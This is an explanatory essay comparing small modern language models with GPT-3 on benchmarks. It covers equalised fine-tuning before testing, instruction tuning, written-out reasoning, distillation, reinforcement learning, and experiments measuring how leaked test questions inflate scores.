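*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026), a larger follow-up involving two members of the original team, tested whether different benchmarks rank models in the same order. It evaluated 61 models on 24 benchmarks, before and after fine-tuning each model on the benchmark's own training questions. Before fine-tuning, two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time on average. Afterwards, they agreed 88% of the time. (The paper reports these results as Kendall's τ, a measure of rank agreement, of 0.52 and 0.76.) Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

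The rankings became more alike after fine-tuning, which should not have happened if fine-tuning merely added noise or drilled each model for one test. Zhang and colleagues also found that a base model's loss before fine-tuning predicted its scores afterward. Loss had poorly predicted the unadjusted scores of models from different developers, as we would expect if some models had received more practice than others.

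Wang and Heckel (2026), who were not part of the original group, accept the diagnosis in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* but criticise the remedy, arguing that the result depends on the practice material. They fine-tuned a small math model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 1,000 examples from each of four public collections, and its score on a 500-problem version of MATH varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. They also point out that the fine-tuning set for MMLU consists largely of reading-comprehension questions, although MMLU tests knowledge.

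Their second point arguably strengthens the original result for MMLU. Reading-comprehension questions could hardly have taught the older models much law or medicine, so the models probably learned the form of the test. The first point does more damage to the GSM8K result. If the choice of math examples can move a score by 16 points, models must be learning more than the form from some examples, or learning the form much better from them. The 2024 study made the comparison fair by using the same 600,000 problems for every model, but that many solved problems could also have taught the weaker models some mathematics.

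Wang and Heckel's own method trains the model without worked solutions. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model trains first on a single question with a known answer, then on the benchmark's questions without their answers. It gives 32 responses to each benchmark question and is rewarded for those that match the most common answer. The choice of the first question changed the final score by less than one point.

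Training on the test's own questions sounds like cheating, even without the answers. To check, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of the problems and tested them on the other half, and the scores were almost the same on both halves. Their method reproduced the main pattern, too. In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra training for reasoning led the base model by an average of 27 points, and the lead nearly vanished once all of them had gone through the procedure. (Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, kept an advantage.)

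They also tried a test that few developers would have prepared for, in which a model diagnoses patients from hospital records. Gemma 3 1B scored 21.9% before the procedure, which is worse than guessing, and 42.3% after it. Its MMLU score of 26.3%, half that of the smaller Qwen3 0.6B, may likewise understate its knowledge.

Practice doesn't always help. In an early informal experiment at the research group EleutherAI, a researcher fine-tuned GPT-Neo 2.7B, an open imitation of GPT-3, on the training sets of many benchmarks at once. The tuned model did much better than the untuned one on one difficult reasoning test, but neither model looked clearly better overall. EleutherAI's software scored most such tests by the likelihood of the answer text, so skill at choosing answer letters would have made little difference. The training was also short, at 1,100 steps across all the tests.

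### Whether this is a capability

Answering in the required form is arguably a capability in itself. People want models that follow a format, and a model that knows the answer but can't pick the right letter is less useful than one that can. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues largely agree. They compare practising for the test to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, at 2,340 metres. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, and the organisers let everyone do it. The researchers would likewise let developers practise as much as they like and give every model the same preparation before comparing them.

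The right comparison depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to use a model as it is should look at the unadjusted score, as Zhang and colleagues say. Someone choosing a base model to train further should prefer the adjusted score, since further training will supply the missing practice. The adjusted score is also the better guide to whether developers have learned to get more out of the same compute.

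The objection is stronger for GSM8K than for MMLU, because writing out the steps of a calculation is most of what GSM8K tests, while choosing a letter is incidental to knowing law or medicine. A model that learned to write out these steps from 600,000 solved problems has gained some arithmetic reasoning, at least for problems of that kind. Equal fine-tuning shows that the skill was easy to add, and that older models could acquire it as well as newer ones.

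### What remains of the lead over GPT-3

The study doesn't compare GPT-3 with a small model directly, since GPT-3 isn't among its 56 models. Most of the "older" models date from 2023, including LLaMA 13B and Llama 2 7B, which already matched GPT-3 on MMLU with about a quarter of its training compute. Whatever made that possible happened before the period in which the study found so little progress.

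The study helps explain why the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 24.9% on MMLU. OpenAI trained that model with about 1.2 × 10²² operations, just below the point where the older models rose above chance. Pythia 6.9B, an open model from EleutherAI, is almost the same size and was also trained on 300 billion tokens. It scored at chance with lettered options too, but Gu and colleagues measured it at 37.7% with cloze scoring. After equal fine-tuning, the Pythia models followed the same trend as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. The small GPT-3 had therefore probably learned a good deal more than its score suggests.

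The full GPT-3 also improved with practice. A fine-tuned version scored 53.9% on MMLU, ten points above the usual figure. Llama 3 8B scores about 67%, so its lead over that version is 13 points instead of 23, and Qwen3 8B's is 23 instead of 33. Fine-tuning would probably not have raised the small models' scores much. With the standard learning rate, it lowered Llama 3 8B's score, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had to use a lower rate. Practice therefore seems to account for about 43% of Llama 3 8B's lead on MMLU and 30% of Qwen3 8B's, though these estimates are rough because nobody has fine-tuned GPT-3 and the small models in the same way.

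The rest is compatible with that result, which concerns models trained with equal compute. Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B both used more training compute than GPT-3, and adjusted scores still rose steadily with compute. The study also found that Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B, a model almost nine times its size that took about the same compute to train. So a developer can use the same compute to train a small model instead of a large one and lose little performance, which is a real gain for anyone who runs the model.

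In mathematics, too, GPT-3 has been trained on the form of the test. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned the full 175-billion-parameter model on GSM8K's own roughly 7,500 practice problems, and it scored about 33%. The Llama 3 8B base model scores 55.3% and Qwen3 8B scores 89.8%. Those two may have been trained on far more problems, but GPT-3 scored far lower even after training on exactly the right form of question.

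## Instruction tuning, reasoning training and larger teachers

Most small models in everyday use have had post-training, which GPT-3 lacked, so comparing them with GPT-3 mixes differences in ability with differences in how readily the models do what they are asked. GPT-3 often didn't do what it was asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that when GPT-3 was asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote three more requests for stories. When asked a question about a piece of code, it sometimes responded with four multiple-choice options. It did answer the code question about half of the time, so it had some of the ability, but users couldn't rely on it.

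### InstructGPT

Ouyang's team at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions in three stages. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these examples. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their preferences. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scored higher. They mixed in ordinary pretraining text to preserve the model's other skills. For the largest version, this training took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

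The contractors then compared answers to prompts from new customers. They preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. The result also held for prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, which should have favored GPT-3.

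On standard tests, however, the same small model was still far behind:

| Test | GPT-3 1.3B | InstructGPT 1.3B | GPT-3 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, no examples | 54.9 | 55.2 | 78.1 |
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage), with examples | 58.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 |
| DROP (calculation from a passage), with examples | 25.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 |
| French to English translation, with examples | 31.4 | 27.7 | 39.9 |

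Instruction tuning barely changed the small model's first two scores and lowered the other two, but it made people prefer the model to one over a hundred times its size. About 57% of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or ideas, where a plain answer is better than fluent text that ignores the request. The experiment shows that a small model can be more helpful than GPT-3 without being more capable. Today's small models also outscore GPT-3 on the tests, which needs a different explanation.

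### GPT-3 with written-out steps

A model's performance in mathematics depends heavily on whether it writes out its working. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can do only limited computation on a long problem before the first token of its answer. If it writes down intermediate results, it can use them in later steps.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight problems with worked solutions in the prompt. This raised the GSM8K score of LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, from 6.5% to 14.3%. With rows of dots in place of the solution steps, it scored 6.4%, and with the steps after the answer, 6.1%. So extra tokens alone were not enough, and the model had to produce the intermediate results before the answer to improve.

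The paper also reports a rise from 15.6% to 46.9% for "GPT-3 175B", but the model it tested was text-davinci-002, a later version with instruction tuning. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, did test the original. They used MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic word problems:

| Prompt | GPT-3 | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
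| Question only | 3.3 | 8.0 | 17.7 |
| Eight examples with answers only | 8.1 | 14.0 | 33.7 |
| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 19.0 | 47.8 | 78.7 |
| Eight examples with worked steps | 44.3 | 36.8 | 93.0 |

The first tuned model did far better than GPT-3 when prompted only with an instruction to think, but GPT-3 did better when both were given worked examples. Tuning seems to have made an existing ability easier to bring out without increasing it. The second tuned model did much better under every prompt, so its ability had probably increased as well, and its scores are a poor guide to what GPT-3 could do.

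Small models of the time gained almost nothing from worked examples. The 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 reached only 6.3% on MultiArith. Wei and colleagues found that models of this size wrote fluent but illogical steps.

Cobbe and colleagues raised the fine-tuned GPT-3's GSM8K score from about 33% by having it write 100 solutions to each problem and training a second model, a verifier, to pick the one most likely to be correct. Kojima and colleagues list the result as 55%, about the same as the Llama 3 8B base model, released in 2024, scores from a single attempt. GPT-3 also had a calculator for this test. Even this score, GPT-3's best, was far below Qwen3 8B's.

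### How small models learn to reason

The simplest method is to fine-tune a model on solutions written by people, but these are expensive. Distillation avoids the cost by having a larger model write them. An early example is *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022), in which text-davinci-002 wrote worked solutions for smaller GPT-3 models to learn from. In the basic version of the experiment, a student with 0.3 billion parameters scored 99% on coin-flip puzzles but only 3% on GSM8K. The teacher's solutions evidently weren't enough for a student that small and lightly pretrained to do well on GSM8K.

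Reinforcement learning needs no written solutions at all, only problems with answers that a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the method. The model writes 16 solutions to a problem, and each earns a reward if its final answer is correct. (There is also a small matter of format, which the reward covers too.) The program then calculates how much better or worse each solution did than the rest of its group:

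advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of 16 solutions are correct and a correct one earns 1 point, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens of correct solutions more likely and those of wrong ones less likely. Nobody grades the individual steps, so whatever habits tend to lead to correct answers become more common.

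DeepSeek applied this to a base model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions also grew much longer and increasingly included checks of earlier steps and attempts at other approaches.

The method can fail with small models, because if all 16 solutions to a problem are wrong, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. DeepSeek's early attempts with a 7-billion-parameter model failed to improve its AIME scores, and its answers became repetitive as they got longer. A later attempt started from Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's instruction-tuned version. Qwen2-Math-7B came out before the first reasoning model, so the model had not learned by copying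 one.

Distillation worked much better. DeepSeek used 800,000 samples produced with R1, its finished reasoning model, to fine-tune several open models, and used no reinforcement learning on them.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
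| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems. The students beat GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model of 2024, by more than 40 points on AIME but did not beat it on GPQA's science questions, which require more knowledge. The Llama result is more reliable evidence, because Qwen2.5 models show signs of having memorised parts of MATH-500. The Llama 3 8B base model scored 20.5% on the full MATH test, so most of the Llama student's 89.1% on MATH-500 seems to come from post-training.

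Distillation may not always be the better choice. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters more than distillation did. Its use of easier tests, including GSM8K, may explain why its results differ. A small model that can already solve some of the problems has correct solutions to learn from during reinforcement learning.

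Developers now often combine the two. In November 2026, webAI released TwIL-8B, an 8.8-billion-parameter model built from an IBM model. According to Le Fil IA's *webAI lance TwIL-8B, un modèle de raisonnement de 8,8 milliards de paramètres* (2026), webAI first fine-tuned it on written-out reasoning and then used reinforcement learning. A further round rewarded shorter reasoning, to produce a version that uses fewer tokens. TwIL-8B scores 98.2% on MATH-500, compared with 96.6% for Qwen3.5 9B. It scores 88.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 75% for DeepSeek-R1, a model about 75 times larger, when that model was new. But DoNews' *webAI发布TwIL-8B开源推理模型，专注数学与代码任务* (2026) notes that TwIL-8B has limited knowledge and doesn't suit general use.

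### New ability or easier access

Reasoning training could teach a model to solve new problems, or it could make the model more reliably produce solutions it already found occasionally. One way to investigate is to give the model several attempts at each problem. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) trained the Qwen3 8B base model with a method that makes its more likely solutions even more likely. On AIME problems, the model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 7.1% to 14.2%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in four attempts rose from 16.7% to 26.7%.

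The paper presents such gains as evidence that the trained model solves problems the untrained one does not. Four attempts are too few to settle this, because the untrained model would usually fail all four on a problem it solves once in fifty attempts. The untrained model also did better with four attempts than the trained model did with one, so at least part of the gain came from more reliably solving problems the untrained model could already solve. That is still a large improvement for someone who asks a question only once.

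### Textbooks and exercises written by larger models

Larger models can also write pretraining text for smaller ones. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues that web text mixes demonstrations of thinking with masses of facts, so a model has to memorise a great deal to learn how to think (quoted in Willison, 2024). A larger model could rewrite this text into a better form for a smaller one, which is why he says models "have to first get larger before they can get smaller". He expects a small model trained this way to reason well but recall less chemistry, and perhaps to score a little lower on MMLU.

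Microsoft's phi series is the best-known attempt. The first model, phi-1 (2023), has 1.3 billion parameters and writes Python code. Microsoft trained it on about 6 billion tokens of web code that a classifier had selected for educational value, and under 1 billion tokens of textbook passages written by GPT-3.5. After this training, it solved 29% of HumanEval, OpenAI's set of 164 short programming problems. Microsoft then fine-tuned it on a much smaller set of exercises, also written by GPT-3.5, and its score rose to about 51%. Later phi models extended the approach to common sense, general knowledge and mathematics.

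The jump from 29% to 51% raised suspicions of contamination. The exercises had the same layout as HumanEval problems, which give the start of a function and a description of what it should do. GPT-3.5 may also have been trained on HumanEval. If so, it could have reworded some of the test problems when asked for thousands of exercises, and a search for exact duplicates would miss them.

Microsoft responded by searching for exercises that resembled test problems in meaning or code structure. It removed more than 40% of the exercises and retrained the model, which still beat StarCoder, an open code model with over ten times as many parameters. This is good evidence that copied problems did not produce most of phi-1's score. It is weaker evidence against a benefit from practicing the test's format, because the remaining exercises kept that format. The result also doesn't rule out contamination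 in later models, and some phi models scored lower on GSM1k, a newly written counterpart to GSM8K, than on the original.

Developers can train on text from larger models without meaning to. DeepSeek says it added no synthetic text to its base model's pretraining data, but found that some of the web pages in that data contained many answers from OpenAI's models. A base model from 2024 or later may therefore have had some distillation before post-training. GPT-3 had no such source because no larger model of its kind existed in 2020.

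Leaving out the teacher's compute, as Mertens and colleagues did for Microsoft's models, can make a large difference to an estimate of a small model's training compute. By the usual formula, pretraining the base model behind DeepSeek-R1 took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion operations, or about ten times GPT-3's compute. The developer can use one teacher for many students, so it would be wrong to attribute all of that compute to one student, but each student's scores depended on it.

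### Thousands of tokens against an immediate answer

Reasoning models use far more tokens than GPT-3, which usually had to answer immediately. On a set of competition problems from 2024, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of thinking per problem, and more than 18,000 on the hardest. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 62.5% of the AIME 2024 problems with answers that averaged about 9,400 tokens.

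Counting tokens exaggerates the small model's advantage, however, because each of its tokens is cheap. At two operations per parameter per token, the Qwen3 model spends

2 × 4 billion × 9,400 ≈ 7.5 × 10¹³ operations

on a problem. GPT-3 would use that up in about 215 tokens, roughly the length of an ordinary worked solution. (This leaves out the cost of looking back over the earlier text, which grows with the length of the answer.) GPT-3 also had to read its prompt. Filling its 2,048-token window with examples took as many operations as an 8-billion-parameter model needs to process 45,000 tokens, although the same examples can serve for many questions.

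Some small models use more than this. Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige4.3-3B is the highest scoring open weights model under 20B total parameters* (2026) reports that this 4.2-billion-parameter model used 121,000 output tokens per task on a collection of difficult tests. That takes at least as much computation as generating 2,900 tokens with GPT-3, which is more than GPT-3's context window could hold.

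So a small model that reasons for thousands of tokens doesn't use an unfair amount of compute compared with a GPT-3 that writes out its working, but it does have an unfair advantage over a GPT-3 that may write only the final answer. Someone choosing a model should still let each one work in the way that suits it and compare the cost. But the resulting scores can't show that 8 billion parameters hold as much knowledge or skill as 175 billion, because the small model was trained to reason and given time to do it.

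More time alone would probably not have been enough for GPT-3 to catch up. When DeepSeek had GPT-4o attempt each AIME 2024 problem 64 times and took the most common answer, GPT-4o's score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Voting works better on easier problems such as those in GSM8K, where it raised PaLM's score from 56.9% to 74.4% in Kojima and colleagues' table. But voting can only help when the right answer is already among the model's most common answers, whereas a reasoning model can detect and correct a mistake.

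Comparing base models that write short solutions is a fairer test of the underlying models. Qwen3 8B scored 60.8% on MATH this way. GPT-3 scored 5.2%, but its prompts showed only final answers because full solutions took up too much space, so its score probably understates what it could do. The understatement can't be very large, because PaLM, which has three times as many parameters, wrote out its solutions and scored only 8.8%.

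## Test questions in the training data

Leaked test questions can raise a model's score without improving its ability. The size of the effect depends on how many copies of the questions are in the training data, how late in training they appear and how much other text the model is trained on. Researchers have measured this by deliberately adding test questions to training data, though mostly with models that have far fewer than 7 billion parameters.

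### How test questions reach the training data

Benchmark creators usually post their questions and answers online so that others can run the test. People copy the files into their own code repositories or post solutions to individual problems, and web crawlers collect both.

Some questions were online before the benchmark existed. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes an educational website that has a large part of MMLU's electrical engineering section, with answers and explanations. The site is in the DataComp-LM collection, which Ai2 used to train OLMo 2. The paper calls this a leak, but the questions may have come from the site, because MMLU's creators gathered them from free online sources. HellaSwag has a similar problem because many of its items come from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles. For 19% of the WikiHow items, OLMo 2's training data contained the last sentence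 of the prompt followed by the correct ending, with a median of 12 copies.

Quality filters can make contamination worse. Godey and colleagues found that the classifiers developers use to pick good web pages tend to give leaked benchmark questions very high scores. They searched for the exact text of each MMLU question and found about 1% of the questions in the first OLMo's training data, but 24% in OLMo 2's. Some matches are weak evidence of a leak, since a question like "Which of the following statements is true?" appears in many places. But OLMo 2 7B trained on only about twice as much text as the original OLMo 7B, so the amount of text can't account for most of the rise.

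Post-training data can contain test questions too, because developers often build it from existing benchmarks. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found at least 49.5% of the test set of the logic puzzle benchmark ZebraLogic in the reinforcement learning data for Ai2's Olmo 3. Ai2 has since fixed the error. Text written by larger models, such as the exercises used to train phi-1, may also contain test questions.

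Whole test questions still leak into training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks by showing them a few test examples and letting them continue. Some models wrote out other test examples, including the options and answers.

Even a leak as large as the one in OLMo 2's training data does not fully explain why a small model outscores GPT-3. OLMo 2 7B scores 62.8% on MMLU. If it had memorised the answers to all the matched questions, which make up 24% of the test, it would still have needed to get 51% of the rest right, while GPT-3 got 43.9% on the whole test. This calculation leaves out reworded copies, but it also assumes perfect memorisation, which is unlikely for a question that appears a few times in trillions of tokens.

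### Training directly on the tests

In an early experiment, described in *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) further trained four existing models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters on benchmark data. In the most extreme version, this data included the test questions and the prompts used in testing. The table gives the models' scores before and after, with LLaMA 65B for comparison.

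| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B, no added data | 64.5 | 52.3 | 48.9 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 24.0 → 52.3 | 23.3 → 70.3 | 2.1 → 3.1 |
| phi-1.5 (1.3B) | 42.9 → 75.1 | 45.0 → 92.9 | 28.5 → 22.8 |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 26.5 → 87.3 | 33.9 → 97.9 | 3.3 → 29.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.0 → 96.3 | 41.3 → 99.2 | 13.0 → 37.6 |

Phi-1.5 beat a model 50 times its size on MMLU when its training data included the test sets. Without the test questions, after training on only the benchmarks' practice questions and prompts, it still scored 55.8% on the easier level of the RACE reading exam, against 53.0% for LLaMA 65B.

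Bigger models memorised more, and the 7-billion-parameter model got nearly every multiple-choice question right. But it reached only 37.6% on GSM8K, and phi-1.5 scored lower there than before. This is likely because a multiple-choice test only requires the model to rank the right option above a few wrong ones, while GSM8K requires it to write a whole solution that reaches the right answer.

No ordinary developer would end training this way by accident. The experiment shows that small models have the capacity to memorise large multiple-choice tests, but it doesn't show what effect a few stray copies in a web crawl would have.

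### Adding copies of MATH to pretraining

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They pretrained models of 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000-problem MATH test set. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues recommended.

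With up to 10 copies of the test problems in their training data, the models scored about the same as those trained on clean text. With around 100 copies, their scores jumped almost to the maximum. The team then reworded the problems without changing the numbers, or changed the numbers without changing the wording. Either change lowered scores to the level of the clean models, which was practically zero. The models had memorized particular solutions and showed no gain in mathematical skill on the altered problems.

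Reciting a solution is hard because the model has to get a long series of tokens right. If it gives each correct token a probability of 0.99 and chooses tokens at random according to their probabilities, it will recite a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. In practice, the later tokens of a memorised solution are usually easier to recall than the earlier ones. Schaeffer and colleagues describe this with

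loss at token t ≈ E + A / t^α

where E, A and α depend on the model and the number of copies. The chance of reciting the whole solution is e raised to minus the sum of these losses. If E is above zero, every further token adds at least E to the sum, so the chance shrinks exponentially with length. With many copies, E falls almost to zero and α can rise above 1. The losses then add up to a limited total however long the solution is, and the model can recite even very long solutions.

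This also makes memorised answers fragile. The scores above come from models that always chose the most likely next token. When the models instead chose tokens at random according to their probabilities, scores fell by up to a factor of 40 in heavily contaminated models, but only by about half in models trained on 10 copies or fewer.

The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up 2% of the largest model's 6.9 billion training tokens. The same share of Llama 3 8B's 15 trillion tokens would be over 200,000 copies. If the effect depends on the test set's share of the training data, accidental leaks could hardly have this effect on a model like Llama 3 8B. But larger models also memorise from fewer copies, so the threshold can't simply be scaled up in proportion to the training data.

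The loss was much more sensitive than the score. One copy brought most models' loss on the test solutions below 3.59, the lowest loss that the team's fitted curves predict for clean training text with unlimited compute. The paper suggests that a single leaked copy can therefore lower loss more than unlimited compute would, which is hard to believe. The predicted floor is extrapolated from tiny models, and a loss of 3.59 corresponds to giving the correct token a typical probability of under 3%. No model that poor at predicting solutions could solve most MATH problems. The fall in loss still shows that one copy leaves a trace in a model, even if ten copies don't noticeably change its score.

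### Dilution and forgetting

Today's small models are trained on so many tokens that their training data is more likely to include test questions. But most of the additional text is unrelated to the tests, and training a model on it weakens its memory of any test questions it saw.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, measured how much test questions in the training data raise scores, using seven benchmarks that included MMLU and HellaSwag. They added some questions to the training data 4, 12, 36 or 144 times and kept 10,000 others out for comparison. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on the recommended 20 tokens per parameter, answered 52% of the unseen questions correctly. It scored 68% on questions it had seen 4 times, 82% on those seen 12 times and 95% on those seen 144 times. Four copies added 16 points on these tests,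 where the model only had to assign the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, whereas ten copies had barely improved the written solutions in MATH.

The effect shrank quickly as models trained on more text. When a 124-million-parameter model trained on twice the recommended number of tokens, including 12 copies of each test question raised its score by 18 points. At 15 times the recommended number, the gain was too small to detect.

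In another run, the team added the questions only during a short early stretch of training, then continued with fresh text. Right after that stretch, the model did much better on the leaked questions. After further training on five times the recommended amount of text, this advantage had disappeared, even for questions the model had seen 144 times. When the team repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using new text, the advantage never fully disappeared.

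Part of the mechanism is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all the parameters slightly at each training step. The direct contribution of an early update therefore fades, and the share of it left after many steps is

remaining share = (1 − γ₁λ) × (1 − γ₂λ) × … × (1 − γₙλ)

where γ is the learning rate at each step and λ is the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, for example, 5% is left after 100,000 steps. The models in the experiment forgot faster than this formula predicts, since new updates also overwrite old ones. Applying the formula to published settings, Bordt and colleagues estimate that the original OLMo 7B had probably forgotten the text from the first 40% of its training. This is an indirect estimate, because an early update can still influence the later ones.

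The researchers also tested this directly on a partly trained OLMo 7B by adding four benchmarks to its training data, each four times. Its scores on them rose by 17 points on average. They then continued ordinary training for 13% of the remaining schedule, and 87% of the gain disappeared. About 2 points remained on HellaSwag and PIQA. The 7-billion-parameter model needed about six times as much new text to forget the benchmark questions as a 1-billion-parameter version did, which is also the ratio of their sizes.

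By that rule, five times the recommended amount of text for an 8-billion-parameter model is 800 billion tokens. Llama 3 8B trained on almost 19 times that much, so anything it memorised only in an early part of training had probably faded by the end. But copies of a popular benchmark are likely to be scattered through the whole crawl, so they would recur throughout training. Bordt's team found that models retained evenly spread copies better than those that came mostly early or mostly late.

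A later replication suggests that heavy contamination has a lasting effect. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, seven times the recommended amount. Four copies of each test question, spread evenly through training, raised the score by only about one point, while 144 copies raised it by 19. Other questions appeared only early in training, and those repeated 144 times still had a statistically significant effect after the model had trained on five times the recommended amount of fresh text. The original paper's phrase "completely forgotten" is therefore too strong for questions repeated that often.

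In Schaeffer's experiment, fresh text also diluted the copies of MATH. Training for up to 16 times longer lowered the clean models' loss on the test solutions but raised the contaminated models' loss. The 93-million-parameter model's loss rose with just one copy of MATH in its training data.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to a modern small model. In *Hubble*, they trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, and added test questions, book passages and invented biographies to the training data up to 256 times each. The 8-billion-parameter models memorised text from fewer copies than the smaller ones. With 100 billion training tokens, adding HellaSwag and PIQA questions just once raised the models' accuracy on them. With 500 billion tokens, the same number of copies had a weaker effect. Adding test questions rarely improved accuracy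 on other questions from the same test, and on WinoGrande it slightly reduced it.

Llama 3 8B was trained on 30 times as much text as the larger Hubble run, and Qwen3 8B on about 70 times as much, so both are well outside the tested range. A few copies of a test question early in their training probably made little difference, but hundreds of copies spread throughout could still matter, and outsiders don't know how many copies the training data contained.

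### Leaks late in training

Models are least likely to forget text from near the end of training, because little comes after it. The Hubble team tested this with 1-billion-parameter models. When the added material appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised it. When it appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised more of it than when the copies were spread evenly. This partly conflicts with Bordt's finding that even spacing has the strongest effect, but the "late" copies in that experiment were only late on average.

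Developers now often save their most carefully chosen text for the end of training, as Ai2 did when it put the Flan instruction data into the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 1.7's training. Text chosen this way is also the most likely to resemble benchmarks, so test questions that leaked into it would inflate scores the most.

Godey and colleagues deliberately created a leak of this kind with an 8-billion-parameter model. They replaced part of its last 100 billion training tokens with test questions from the benchmarks used to evaluate it, sometimes with the answer options reordered. Benchmark text had to make up 16% of the mix for the model to match Qwen2 7B's average score. The version they released scored 64.9% on MMLU, compared with 52.0% for an otherwise similar model trained without the test sets. On HellaSwag, the difference was about two points.

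These gains are much smaller than those in the 2023 experiment, where Llama 2 7B reached 96% on MMLU. The team suggests that the ordinary text in the mix kept the model from simply memorising the tests. This large, deliberate leak added 13 points on MMLU, so an accidental leak during pretraining is unlikely to explain all of Llama 3 8B's 23-point lead over GPT-3.

The contaminated model also improved on CareQA, a set of medical questions that was not in the mix. Its score rose from 39.4% to 56.3% in the 16% version. On three other tests outside the mix, the score changed by less than two points. The leaked questions evidently helped with CareQA. MMLU has several medical subjects and the same multiple-choice format, so the model may have learned useful facts, become practised at the format or both.

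Post-training can make the effect of an earlier leak more or less visible in a model's scores. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) found that in contaminated Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models, post-training brought back the effect of earlier leaks, raising scores by up to 4 points. After fine-tuning on worked answers, the contaminated models did better on GSM8K and MBPP, but not on the related GSMPlus and HumanEval. With reinforcement learning, the advantage on mathematics shrank as the models got larger. This makes sense if rewarding correct answers teaches the model to solve problems instead of reciting their answers.

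Schaeffer's team found that fine-tuning on MATH's practice problems helped models trained on few leaked copies of the test questions but raised the test loss of models trained on more than 10. These heavily contaminated models were apparently forgetting the memorised solutions faster than they were learning to solve new problems. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since the first added the leaked questions to already trained models and measured scores, while Schaeffer's team included them from the start of training and measured loss.

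### Reworded questions

The leaks described so far were exact copies of test questions, apart from changes such as shuffled options. Training data can also contain test questions in different words. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test questions, and it scored about as well as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Standard filters, which look for copied text, failed to catch the reworded questions.

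In the MATH experiment, by contrast, rewording the problems removed the whole benefit of the leak. Those models had at most 344 million parameters and saw the same wording each time, so training did little to make them learn anything except the wording. A 13-billion-parameter model can already recognize when two differently worded questions have the same meaning.

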